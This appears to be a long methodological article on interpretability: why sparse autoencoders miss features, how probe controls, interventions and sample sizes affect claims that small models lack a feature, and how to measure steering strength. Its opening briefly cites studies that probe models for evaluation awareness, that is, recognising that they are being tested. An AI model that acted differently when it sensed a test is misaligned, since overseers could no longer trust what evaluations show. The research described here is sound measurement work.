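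None of these studies found a size below which the signal disappears. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 0.711 in Manek's tests, and Nayan and colleagues measured 0.753 for the base version of Qwen2 0.5B, higher than for Qwen3 14B. On this measure, a minimum size between 3 and 8 billion parameters looks very unlikely. But models with half a billion parameters may only detect that a text looks like a benchmark question, which is much easier than recognising a test in an unfamiliar form.

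## Why can a sparse autoencoder miss a feature that the model has?

The studies of evaluation awareness used probes, which test for a concept the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary that best reconstructs the model's activations, so it can easily lack a separate latent for a concept that the model represents. When this happens in the smaller of two models, the result looks the same as a size threshold.

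### Frequent concepts come first

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training adjusts them to make the average loss over many tokens as low as possible. Suppose that coffee is relevant to a share p of tokens. On each of those tokens, a coffee latent would reduce the reconstruction error, but it would also add one more non-zero value, which costs λ. If the net saving on each token is Δ, the latent lowers the average loss by

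$$p_{\text{coffee}} \times \Delta_{\text{coffee}}.$$

A dictionary with room for F latents does best when it covers the F concepts with the largest products of frequency and Δ. If two concepts have the same Δ, one that appears once in 10,000 tokens has a product 100 times as large as one that appears once in a million. The dictionary can also leave out a common concept if its Δ is small, for instance because latents for related concepts already reconstruct most of its direction.

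This account is simplified, because the value of each latent depends on which others the dictionary contains. But Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet fit its main prediction.

### London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. To see which concepts had a latent, they ran prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and recorded the five most active latents at the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

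Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest dictionary, with about 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, and none for the other 13 or so.

They also checked whether the dictionaries had latents for 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Names common in text resembling the dictionaries' training data usually had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. A name had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, meaning those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens. The table gives this figure for each dictionary. Its last column counts the latents related to San Francisco that correspond to a single one in the narrowest dictionary.

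| Latents | Working latents | Approximate frequency for an even chance | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 11.7 million | Once in 12 million tokens | 11 |

The widest dictionary therefore had 11 latents for San Francisco while the search found none for about 13 London boroughs.

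On this pattern, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. If this held for the Gemma dictionaries, which the Anthropic study didn't cover, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 16,000 tokens, and one with 65,536 latents would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 65,000. If coffee came up once in 30,000 tokens, the narrower dictionary would probably lack a coffee latent and the wider one would probably have one.

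The 60% figure for the boroughs may be too low. A borough's latent could have ranked sixth or had a label that mentioned only London, and the dictionaries covered only one layer. A dictionary can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

It is also unclear whether the model's training text or the dictionary's matters. Sonnet and its dictionaries learned from similar text, so a name that was rare for one was rare for the other. This complicates comparisons between model sizes. Under the quantization model, a small model is most likely to lack rare concepts, and a narrow dictionary is also most likely to leave them out, so either could explain a missing latent for a rare concept.

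### A threshold that depends on dictionary width

A comparison in *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how dictionary width could produce a false threshold between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers looked for latents that respond to instructions in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each instruction, such as "Translate the sentence to French", they made 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, using six wordings in several languages. They ranked the latents by how often the instruction activated them, then read the texts that activated the highest-ranked ones.

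In Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents yielded almost no interpretable ones, while a dictionary of about 65,000 worked well. In the two larger models, even the smallest dictionaries were enough. A study that used only the smallest dictionary for each model would therefore have found instruction latents at 8 and 9 billion parameters but not at 2 billion, and could easily have reported a size threshold in between. With a dictionary four times as large for the same 2B model, the study would not have found that threshold.

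The evidence is thin, because He and colleagues describe it in one paragraph of an appendix and give no counts. It is also unclear why the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, needed the wider dictionary, since it had more latents than Gemma 2 9B relative to the size of its residual stream. Its narrow dictionary may have been unusually sparse, or the model may spread an instruction over more directions. The second possibility would be a real difference in how the models represent instructions, but both would still represent them.

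Even the wider dictionary had no single latent for "translate into French". When He and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with only the top-ranked latent, the model never followed the instruction. When they used the top 15 together, it followed the instruction at least partly about 70% of the time and fully about 25%. A search for one matching latent can therefore fail because the dictionary divides the concept among many.

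### What a wider dictionary adds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different widths on the same model, so model size can't explain differences between them. It uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 dictionaries have between 768 and 98,304 latents.

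Their test was to take a latent from a wider dictionary and add it to a narrower one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the narrower dictionary already covered that information and was now counting it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent with direction w as new if

$$\max_j \frac{w \cdot v_j}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert} < \theta,$$

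where the v_j are the directions in the narrower dictionary. They set θ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at how well different values predicted the effect on reconstruction.

In an early version of this comparison, about 35% of the latents in the wider dictionaries were new, though the share varied between pairs. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents (657) were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all of these new latents to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The shares are rough because they depend on θ, but they do show that a narrow dictionary can miss some information altogether, not just describe it more coarsely.

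### Splitting and absorption

The remaining latents in a wider dictionary mostly represent the same information as the smaller dictionary's latents, divided differently. In splitting, several more specific latents replace a single one, as with San Francisco. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B when they looked for latents that respond to a word's first letter. One latent responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". A classifier using two latents recognised the letter much better than one using only the best latent. A researcher looking for a single "starts with L" latent would have found one that covered only half of the concept.

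A wider dictionary can add rare concepts, but it can also lose general ones by merging them into combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty but leaves no latent for blue.

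Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent is still there and seems to work. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The second latent's direction matched a probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

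Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to answer that the word starts with S. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before zeroing it. The model did represent the first letter of "short", but the dictionary encoded that information in the "short" latent instead of in a "starts with S" latent.

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so separate latents for the word and the letter would both be active each time, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent includes the letter, the SAE can reconstruct the input equally well with one active latent. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with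 another. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption can happen even when the overlap is imperfect, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A coffee latent could fail to activate on "espresso" because an espresso latent already includes the coffee direction. If the researcher's test sentences all mention espresso, the coffee latent will seem to be missing.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. None of the Gemma dictionaries had first-letter latents that performed as well as a linear probe trained on the same activations, so the shortfall came from the dictionaries, not the model. The study covered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, so it doesn't show whether absorption is more or less common in larger models.

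### Training text, layers and labels

A dictionary may also miss a feature because it was trained on too little text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 until the dictionaries' error stopped falling. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much text. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the requirement grows in direct proportion to width if each latent needs a fixed number of examples. Gao and colleagues agree that the slower growth they measured can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no examples. A wide dictionary trained on the same amount of text as a narrow one may therefore be undertrained, and its rarest latents are probably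 the worst affected.

Some latents stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues found that as many as 90% did when they took no steps to prevent it. With better methods, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million working latents, more than Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary had. A dictionary's total number of latents can therefore be a poor guide to how many concepts it covers.

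Whether a search finds a feature also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, He and colleagues found a latent for French that ranked second among those responding to the translation instruction. The best match ranked eighth one layer earlier and between 12th and 15th in the three layers before that, where it increasingly responded to other languages too. No French-related latent appeared in the top 15 before layer 21, so a search limited to the middle layers would have found none.

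Even when the right latent exists, a search through automatic labels may not find it. A coffee latent labelled "items on a café menu" won't come up in a search for "coffee". Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method mostly measured whether the label covered the cases where the latent fired and gave little weight to whether it excluded the cases where the latent didn't. They say this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

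### Larger models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries of different widths on a series of models built like GPT-4 but of different sizes, allowing 32 active latents per token. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly for them as the width increased. If every model gets a dictionary of the same width, more of a larger model's activations therefore go unexplained, so a feature could seem to vanish as models grow.

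That bias is the opposite of the instruction result, in which the smaller model needed the wider dictionary. The two findings are compatible because reconstruction error averages over everything in the activations, while the instruction study covered only the few latents that responded to an instruction. But they mean we can't correct for dictionary width by assuming it always favours the same model.

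Even very wide dictionaries miss a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also fit their results better by assuming that some error would remain at any width. This error may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

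### Latents that respond to words

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has a feature because a latent has a convincing label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built from Llama. In each model, they compared latents' activity on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 latents whose activity differed most.

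They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made 45% to 90% of the latents measurably more active. For a sample of the remaining latents, they had another language model write non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

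Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity encourages this. In their simplified account, reasoning text produces a constant cue, such as the word "wait", plus a second component that varies over m dimensions with the wording and the steps. If that component has strength b and the SAE penalises the size of its latents' values by λ, then even a perfect dictionary keeps at most this share of the component's squared length, on average:

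$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

When λ is half of b, the limit is 48% for 16 dimensions and 5% for 64. The cue survives much more easily because it lies along a single direction.

After the second test, no reasoning features remained among the latents examined in either model. The word-insertion test alone would have suggested that the larger model had about twice as many reasoning features as the smaller one. On average, 33% of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B passed that test, compared with 17% in Gemma 3 4B, although both dictionaries had 16,384 latents. Both models may still represent reasoning across many latents or in a nonlinear form, which Ma and colleagues didn't test.

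### What a fair comparison holds constant

Researchers can match dictionary widths between two models in several ways, which can lead to different choices of width. They can give both dictionaries the same number of latents, as Hanna and Ameisen did for Qwen3, but the larger model then has fewer latents per residual stream dimension. If they keep that ratio fixed instead, they would compare the 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one of about 102,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. They can also widen each dictionary until both have the same reconstruction error.

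The number of latents per residual-stream entry varies widely in practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that the three Sonnet dictionaries had between 83 and 2,833 latents per entry, if Sonnet's residual stream was as wide as GPT-3's. Its author's team mostly used two per entry. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for any task. For a comparison of model sizes, that means training autoencoders of several widths on each model and checking whether the latent appears at any width for the smaller model.

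The dictionaries should also be trained on the same text, since a concept's frequency affects whether it gets a latent, and training should continue until the error stops falling. They also need the same average number of active latents per token. Chanin and colleagues found that latents in very sparse dictionaries tend to be usually right when they fire but miss many cases, while those in less sparse dictionaries tend to catch more cases but are wrong more often when they fire.

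An SAE can also miss a feature because of the scale of the activations. If one direction has values 100 times as large as another, the same relative error adds 10,000 times as much to the loss in the larger direction. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, showed with artificial data that rescaling alone can change which features an SAE recovers. In one experiment, removing a 100-fold difference in scale raised the recovery score from 0.506 to 0.913, where 1 means a perfect match. In another, with features generated differently, removing it lowered the score from 0.836 to 0.482. Two models with the same features could therefore yield different latents because their activations have different scales.

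Researchers should compare layers at the same relative depth in each model, or search every layer. Ma and colleagues used layers 17, 22 and 27 in both Gemma 3 models, although the 12-billion-parameter model is deeper. Researchers should test every latent on the same texts, without relying on labels, and try small groups of latents as well as single ones. They should check any latent they find for word triggers, using the same check in both models. If they still find no matching latent in the smaller model, they can train a probe on its activations to see whether the sparse autoencoder missed a feature that the model has.

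## What would show that a small model lacks a feature?

One good test can show that a model has a feature, but failed tests can't prove that it lacks one, because a better test might still find it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) argues that a failed search is evidence about the method and the cases tested, not about the model as a whole. Some claims of absence are still much stronger than others. The table lists five that a researcher might make about coffee in a 3-billion-parameter model, from weakest to strongest.

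| Claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A search found no coffee feature | A feature that this method would easily have found | Other layers and methods, or a gap in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary |
| No linear probe can read coffee at any layer or token | A clear direction for coffee | A nonlinear representation, or a probe with too few training examples |
| No flexible probe can read it either | Most nonlinear representations that a probe could learn from the available examples | Information that needs a larger probe or more examples |
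| Intervening on the activations does not change what the model writes about coffee | A representation that the model depends on at the places tested | Spare copies of the information, or use elsewhere in the model |
| Light fine-tuning does not bring the concept out | A concept that the model has but rarely expresses, or could easily learn | Longer or different training |

Even showing that a linear probe can't find the feature requires care. A transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the researcher has to probe at a token that comes after all the relevant text. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a study of small grammars learned by a network, provides a useful example. Its probes read each symbol at the last token that symbol depends on. The researchers fitted one probe to the input and one after every layer, then reported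 the best result.

### Weak probes and strong probes

A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can find information that a linear probe misses. Lee and colleagues describe one that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But *PoolBench* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that both kinds of probe scored near chance on the hardest concepts.

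A flexible probe can learn the concept by itself, and so seem to find a feature that the model lacks. If the activations preserve the words of a text, a large enough probe with enough labelled examples can work out from those words whether the text is about coffee. The probe could even be an 8-billion-parameter language model, and we would learn almost nothing from its success about the 3-billion-parameter model it was reading. A weak probe is less likely to learn the concept by itself, but it can miss a feature that exists.

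The standard remedy is a control task, which measures how much a probe can learn without help from the model. Hewitt and Liang developed the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, nothing in its training would lead the model to represent them, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

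| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Accuracy and selectivity could also disagree between model sizes, because a wider residual stream gives a linear probe more weights and so more capacity to memorise.

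For concepts that don't belong to single words, the control has to match whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would help a model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

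A control task can also overturn an apparently strong result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural-network probes on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name the usual colour of an object. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but control probes with shuffled labels did at least as well. There are so few common colours that a probe can fit most of them in its top ten without using the activations.

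Control tasks have their own weakness, because they rely on the assumption that a high control score comes from memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, but another test in the study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a longer description, even if its final accuracy is high.

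### Can a linear probe succeed on an untrained model?

A linear probe can also succeed without the model having learned anything about the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that a wide enough network with random weights turns its input into so many combinations that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target. In their simulation with two hidden variables, linear probes on an untrained network became almost perfect at a width of about 100.

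Probes for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes reached an average R² of 0.88 on a trained model from DINOv3, a family of image models. On an untrained copy, the average was 0.33 with the same settings and 0.66 with better-tuned ones. Training clearly helped, but much of the score didn't depend on it.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore suggest three further checks. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the variation in the activations the concept can predict. The second tests whether the concept accounts for the directions in which the activations vary most. The third trains a probe on one style of data and tests it on another. These checks have limits too, since a rare concept may account for very little of the variation even if the model has a direction that represents it well.

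The choice of check can reverse a comparison between model sizes. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the ordinary probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reversed R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions were easier to read from the larger model but accounted for a smaller share of its activity. These are image models, so language models may behave differently. But a comparison of language models should at least include an untrained copy of each size, because larger models are usually wider, and that alone could make them easier to probe.

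### Interventions that leave the information in place

When researchers remove the direction that a probe found and the model's output doesn't change, they often conclude that the model doesn't need the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be wrong, because removing one direction may leave the information intact.

Suppose a model stores the same coffee signal y in two places, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can still read the second copy, and so can the rest of the model. Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one case, a probe scored 0.987 before the removal, and a new probe scored 0.988 afterward.

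A better method keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In the two pretrained models Jiang tested this way, the method reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. This method still removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

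Interventions can produce misleading effects as well as misleading failures. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models a hint naming a wrong answer and tested whether their later explanations drew on it. In the strongest case, a direction for the hint had a clear effect, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. When an intervention fails, Eftekharizadeh's rule allows only the conclusion "not established".

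A model can also fail the probe tests and pass an intervention test. Nadaf studied 72 combinations of task and model. In ten of them, steering made the model give the right answer even though that answer couldn't be decoded from the unsteered activations with the model's output layer. Neural-network probes found the answer in five of the ten, but no method could decode it in the other five. Nadaf suggests that the steering direction works like an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. If so, the answer doesn't have to be in the activations before steering. The probes may also have missed the answer in some of the five, because each task had fewer than 100 words and only a fifth of those were used for testing.

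### What light fine-tuning can recover

Sometimes a model has the relevant information and needs only a tiny adjustment to use it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. It answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Some of that separation came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe reached 0.82 even when the model saw no premises.

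The model's preference for "YES" over "NO" was also usually stronger when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.89), but the model answered "YES" every time. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can reveal concepts that need a larger adjustment to appear. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly while representations change slowly. If fine-tuning also restores behaviour quickly, a concept that appears after a few examples was probably already in the model.

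However, longer fine-tuning can teach a model a concept it lacked, just as a strong probe can learn a concept the model doesn't represent. Researchers can check for this by also fine-tuning the model on an invented rule of similar complexity. If the model needs 50 examples to use the coffee concept and 5,000 to learn the invented rule, it probably already had most of what it needed for coffee. If both take 5,000, fine-tuning probably taught it both.

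### How many test items are enough?

Many failed probes may simply reflect small test sets. Suppose a coffee probe has a true accuracy of 0.60 on the small model, where guessing would give 0.50. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, its accuracy on n texts has to exceed

$$0.50 + 1.645 \times \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 80 texts, the bar is 0.592. The measured accuracy varies around 0.60 with a standard error of 0.055, so it clears the bar only about 56% of the time. Eighty is also the number of test prompts per state that Li and colleagues' description of their metacognition study implies. To succeed 90% of the time, the researcher needs

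$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.50 + 1.282 \times \sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40}}{0.60 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 210.$$

Weaker signals need far more.

| True accuracy of the probe | Chance of detecting it with 80 items | Items needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 23% | about 850 |
| 0.60 | 56% | about 210 |
| 0.70 | 98% | about 50 |

These figures assume the texts are independent, but texts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template has m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n texts give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 texts give about as much information as 530 independent ones. Villuri and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole logical structures instead of single questions when they calculated their margins of error.

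A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the feature is absent either. If a probe gets exactly half of 80 items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.39 to 0.61, which includes the weak signal in the example. To claim absence, the researcher has to decide in advance how small a signal would be negligible and show that the interval's upper limit is below that.

Without such a limit, it is unclear what "absent" means. Villuri's team tested Qwen3 0.6B on following long paths through a grid and described a probe AUROC of 0.58 as essentially nothing. But with 1,600 independent trials, that score would be more than five standard errors above chance.

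### Testing the difference between two models

A significant result at 8 billion parameters and a non-significant one at 3 billion do not show that the models differ, though researchers sometimes conclude that they do. Suppose a probe gets 49 of 80 texts right on the larger model and 46 on the smaller one. The p-values are about 0.03 and 0.11, so only the larger model's result is significant. But the gap is only 3.75 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the smaller model could easily score higher on a new set of texts.

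The researcher should test the difference itself. If both models read the same texts, only the texts on which the two probes disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the larger model's probe gets right, and c the number that only the smaller model's probe gets right. For independent texts, the difference in standard errors is approximately

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

With 400 texts, b = 80 and c = 40, the accuracies differ by 10 points and z is about 3.7, which is strong evidence of a real gap.

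Comparing two models usually takes more data than comparing one model with chance, because both scores are uncertain. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.60 from 0.70 with the same 90% success rate takes about 390 texts if the two probes make independent errors. Distinguishing 0.60 from chance (0.50) takes 210, although both gaps are 10 points. The comparison between models takes fewer texts if the probes tend to fail on the same ones.

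### Checking the probe and the prompts

A positive control is a concept that the model is known to represent, which the researcher tries to read with the same pipeline used for the target concept. If the pipeline misses the control, its failure to find the target is little evidence that the model lacks it. For example, Sion tested whether Gemma 4 31B, while choosing between two routes described in text, represented where the rejected route led. The first probe did no better than chance, but Sion then found that the same kind of probe also couldn't identify labels printed in the prompt.

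Sion redesigned the experiment and added a positive control, in which the probe had to identify the first stop on the chosen route from 12 candidates. The probe scored 40% on the control, below the required 80%, so Sion classed its chance-level score on the rejected route as inconclusive. With more data and a layer chosen using the control, the probe scored 89% on the control. Its score on the rejected route was 52%, which was not significantly above chance.

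Even that result applied to only one ordering of the prompt. With another order, a probe that also used the model's activations at the place names reached 70%. Sion decided against a larger follow-up on the original order because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

A comprehension check tests whether the model understands the prompts meant to evoke the concept. Sion had planned to use Qwen3 4B, but the model chose the better route in only 9 of 16 simple cases, below the required 70%. A probe could therefore have failed on that model because the model misunderstood the task, rather than because it lacked the feature. Small size was not the obvious reason it failed the check, since two of the three models with about 32 billion parameters also failed.

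A comprehension check can also wrongly reject a model. In Villuri's study, Qwen3 0.6B carried the relevant information but would have failed any check based on its written answers. Even the larger Qwen3 8B scored lower than Qwen3 4B when answering freely, at 85% against 93%, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". A fairer check compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and corrects for any constant bias toward one answer.

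### A test of one concept at 3 and 8 billion parameters

To test the claim that a feature is absent at 3 billion parameters and present at 8 billion, a researcher needs a harder concept than coffee. A better choice would be one that takes several steps to work out, such as "this character is wrong about what is in the cup".

The main comparison could be between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Those models differ in training as well as size, so the researcher would repeat the test on Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, and on Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, a pair trained on identical text. The researcher would use only base models and compare each with an untrained copy.

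The texts would come in pairs that use the same sentences in a different order. In one story, Anna leaves the kitchen, Ben replaces her coffee with tea, and Anna comes back. In the other, Ben replaces the coffee before Anna leaves, so she knows about it. Both stories end with the same sentence, and only the order of events shows whether Anna is wrong about her drink. An extra set of pairs would test whether the probe has learned only that order. These pairs would add that Anna watched through the window, so she would be right in both versions and the probe's output should no longer depend on the order.

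The researcher would write about 500 plots, with ten versions of each that vary the people, places and objects. They would use 200 plots to train the probes, 100 to choose settings and 200 for the final test, with no plot in more than one group. This follows Eftekharizadeh, who used separate data for developing a method, choosing its settings and testing it, and ran the final test only once.

The researcher would train difference-of-means, logistic-regression and small neural-network probes after every layer of each model. The probes would use activations from the last token and the average over the closing sentence. The researcher would then use the 100 selection plots to choose the layer, token and settings for each kind of probe. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels should give a score near 0.50, and a much higher score would suggest that information had leaked between the groups.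 The untrained copies would show how much the probes can learn from word order alone.

Two checks come before the main result. The positive control would use the same pipeline to detect whether the cup now holds coffee or tea, and the pipeline would have to reach 80% on both models. In the comprehension check, each model would answer questions about what is in the cup and where Anna was when Ben changed it. The questions must not cover what Anna believes, because that is the concept under test, and a model that could answer reliably would already have the information.

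The probe gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the story in which Anna is wrong, so guessing gives 0.50 and no cut-off is needed. Before opening the test set, the researcher would publish this rule:

- The feature is **present** if the lower 95% limit on a probe's accuracy is above 0.70, the probe beats its score on the untrained copy by at least 0.10, and it passes the window test.
- The feature is **not readable** if the upper 95% limit is below 0.55 for every kind of probe.
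- Anything else is **unresolved**, and the paired test shows whether the two models differ.

The 200 test plots give 2,000 pairs, equivalent to about 1,050 independent pairs if versions of a plot have a correlation of 0.1. With one-sided confidence limits, a probe with no signal to detect would then meet the 0.55 limit about 94% of the time.

If the feature is not readable in the smaller model, the researcher would next try interventions and fine-tuning. Copying activations from one story of a pair into the other tests whether the model's prediction of what Anna will say changes, and doesn't require a probe direction. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions about characters' beliefs, with an invented rule for comparison, tests whether the model was already close to representing the concept.

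| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The smaller model's positive control fails | The pipeline is too weak to test for absence |
| The smaller model fails the comprehension check | The stories may be too hard, so the probe result doesn't count |
| The feature is not present in the larger model | The study has no difference in presence to explain |
| The feature is present in both models | There is no size threshold between these two models |
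| Present in the larger model, unresolved in the smaller | The feature may be weaker in the smaller model, if the paired test finds a gap |
| Only the neural-network probe succeeds on the smaller model | The smaller model may represent the concept nonlinearly |
| No probe succeeds on the smaller model, but an intervention or light fine-tuning does | The probes missed something, or the model can learn the concept quickly |
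| Every test fails on the smaller model and the controls pass | There is strong evidence that this particular model lacks the feature |

The last result would still concern only one 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2 3B. If Qwen 2.5 3B had the feature, parameter count alone couldn't explain why Llama 3.2 3B lacked it.

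## Does steering work differently in small and mid-sized models?

Researchers may first suspect a size threshold when steering works in one model but not in a smaller one. For example, adding a coffee direction might make an 8-billion-parameter model write about coffee but leave a 3-billion-parameter model's output unchanged. Before researchers attribute this difference to size, they need to know that they steered both models equally strongly.

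### How strong is the push?

Steering adds αv to the activation h, where v is the direction and α a coefficient. The direction has to come from the model itself, or from another model by way of some translation. The same α can be a large push in one model and a small one in another, because activations differ in length. Each layer of a modern transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it, so what matters is the length of the added vector relative to the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength as

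$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r},$$

where r is the average length of the model's unsteered activations at that layer. Suppose v has a length of 5 and α is 1. If activations are typically 50 long, η is 0.10, but if they are 100 long, it is only 0.05. When v is perpendicular to the activation, a relative strength of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

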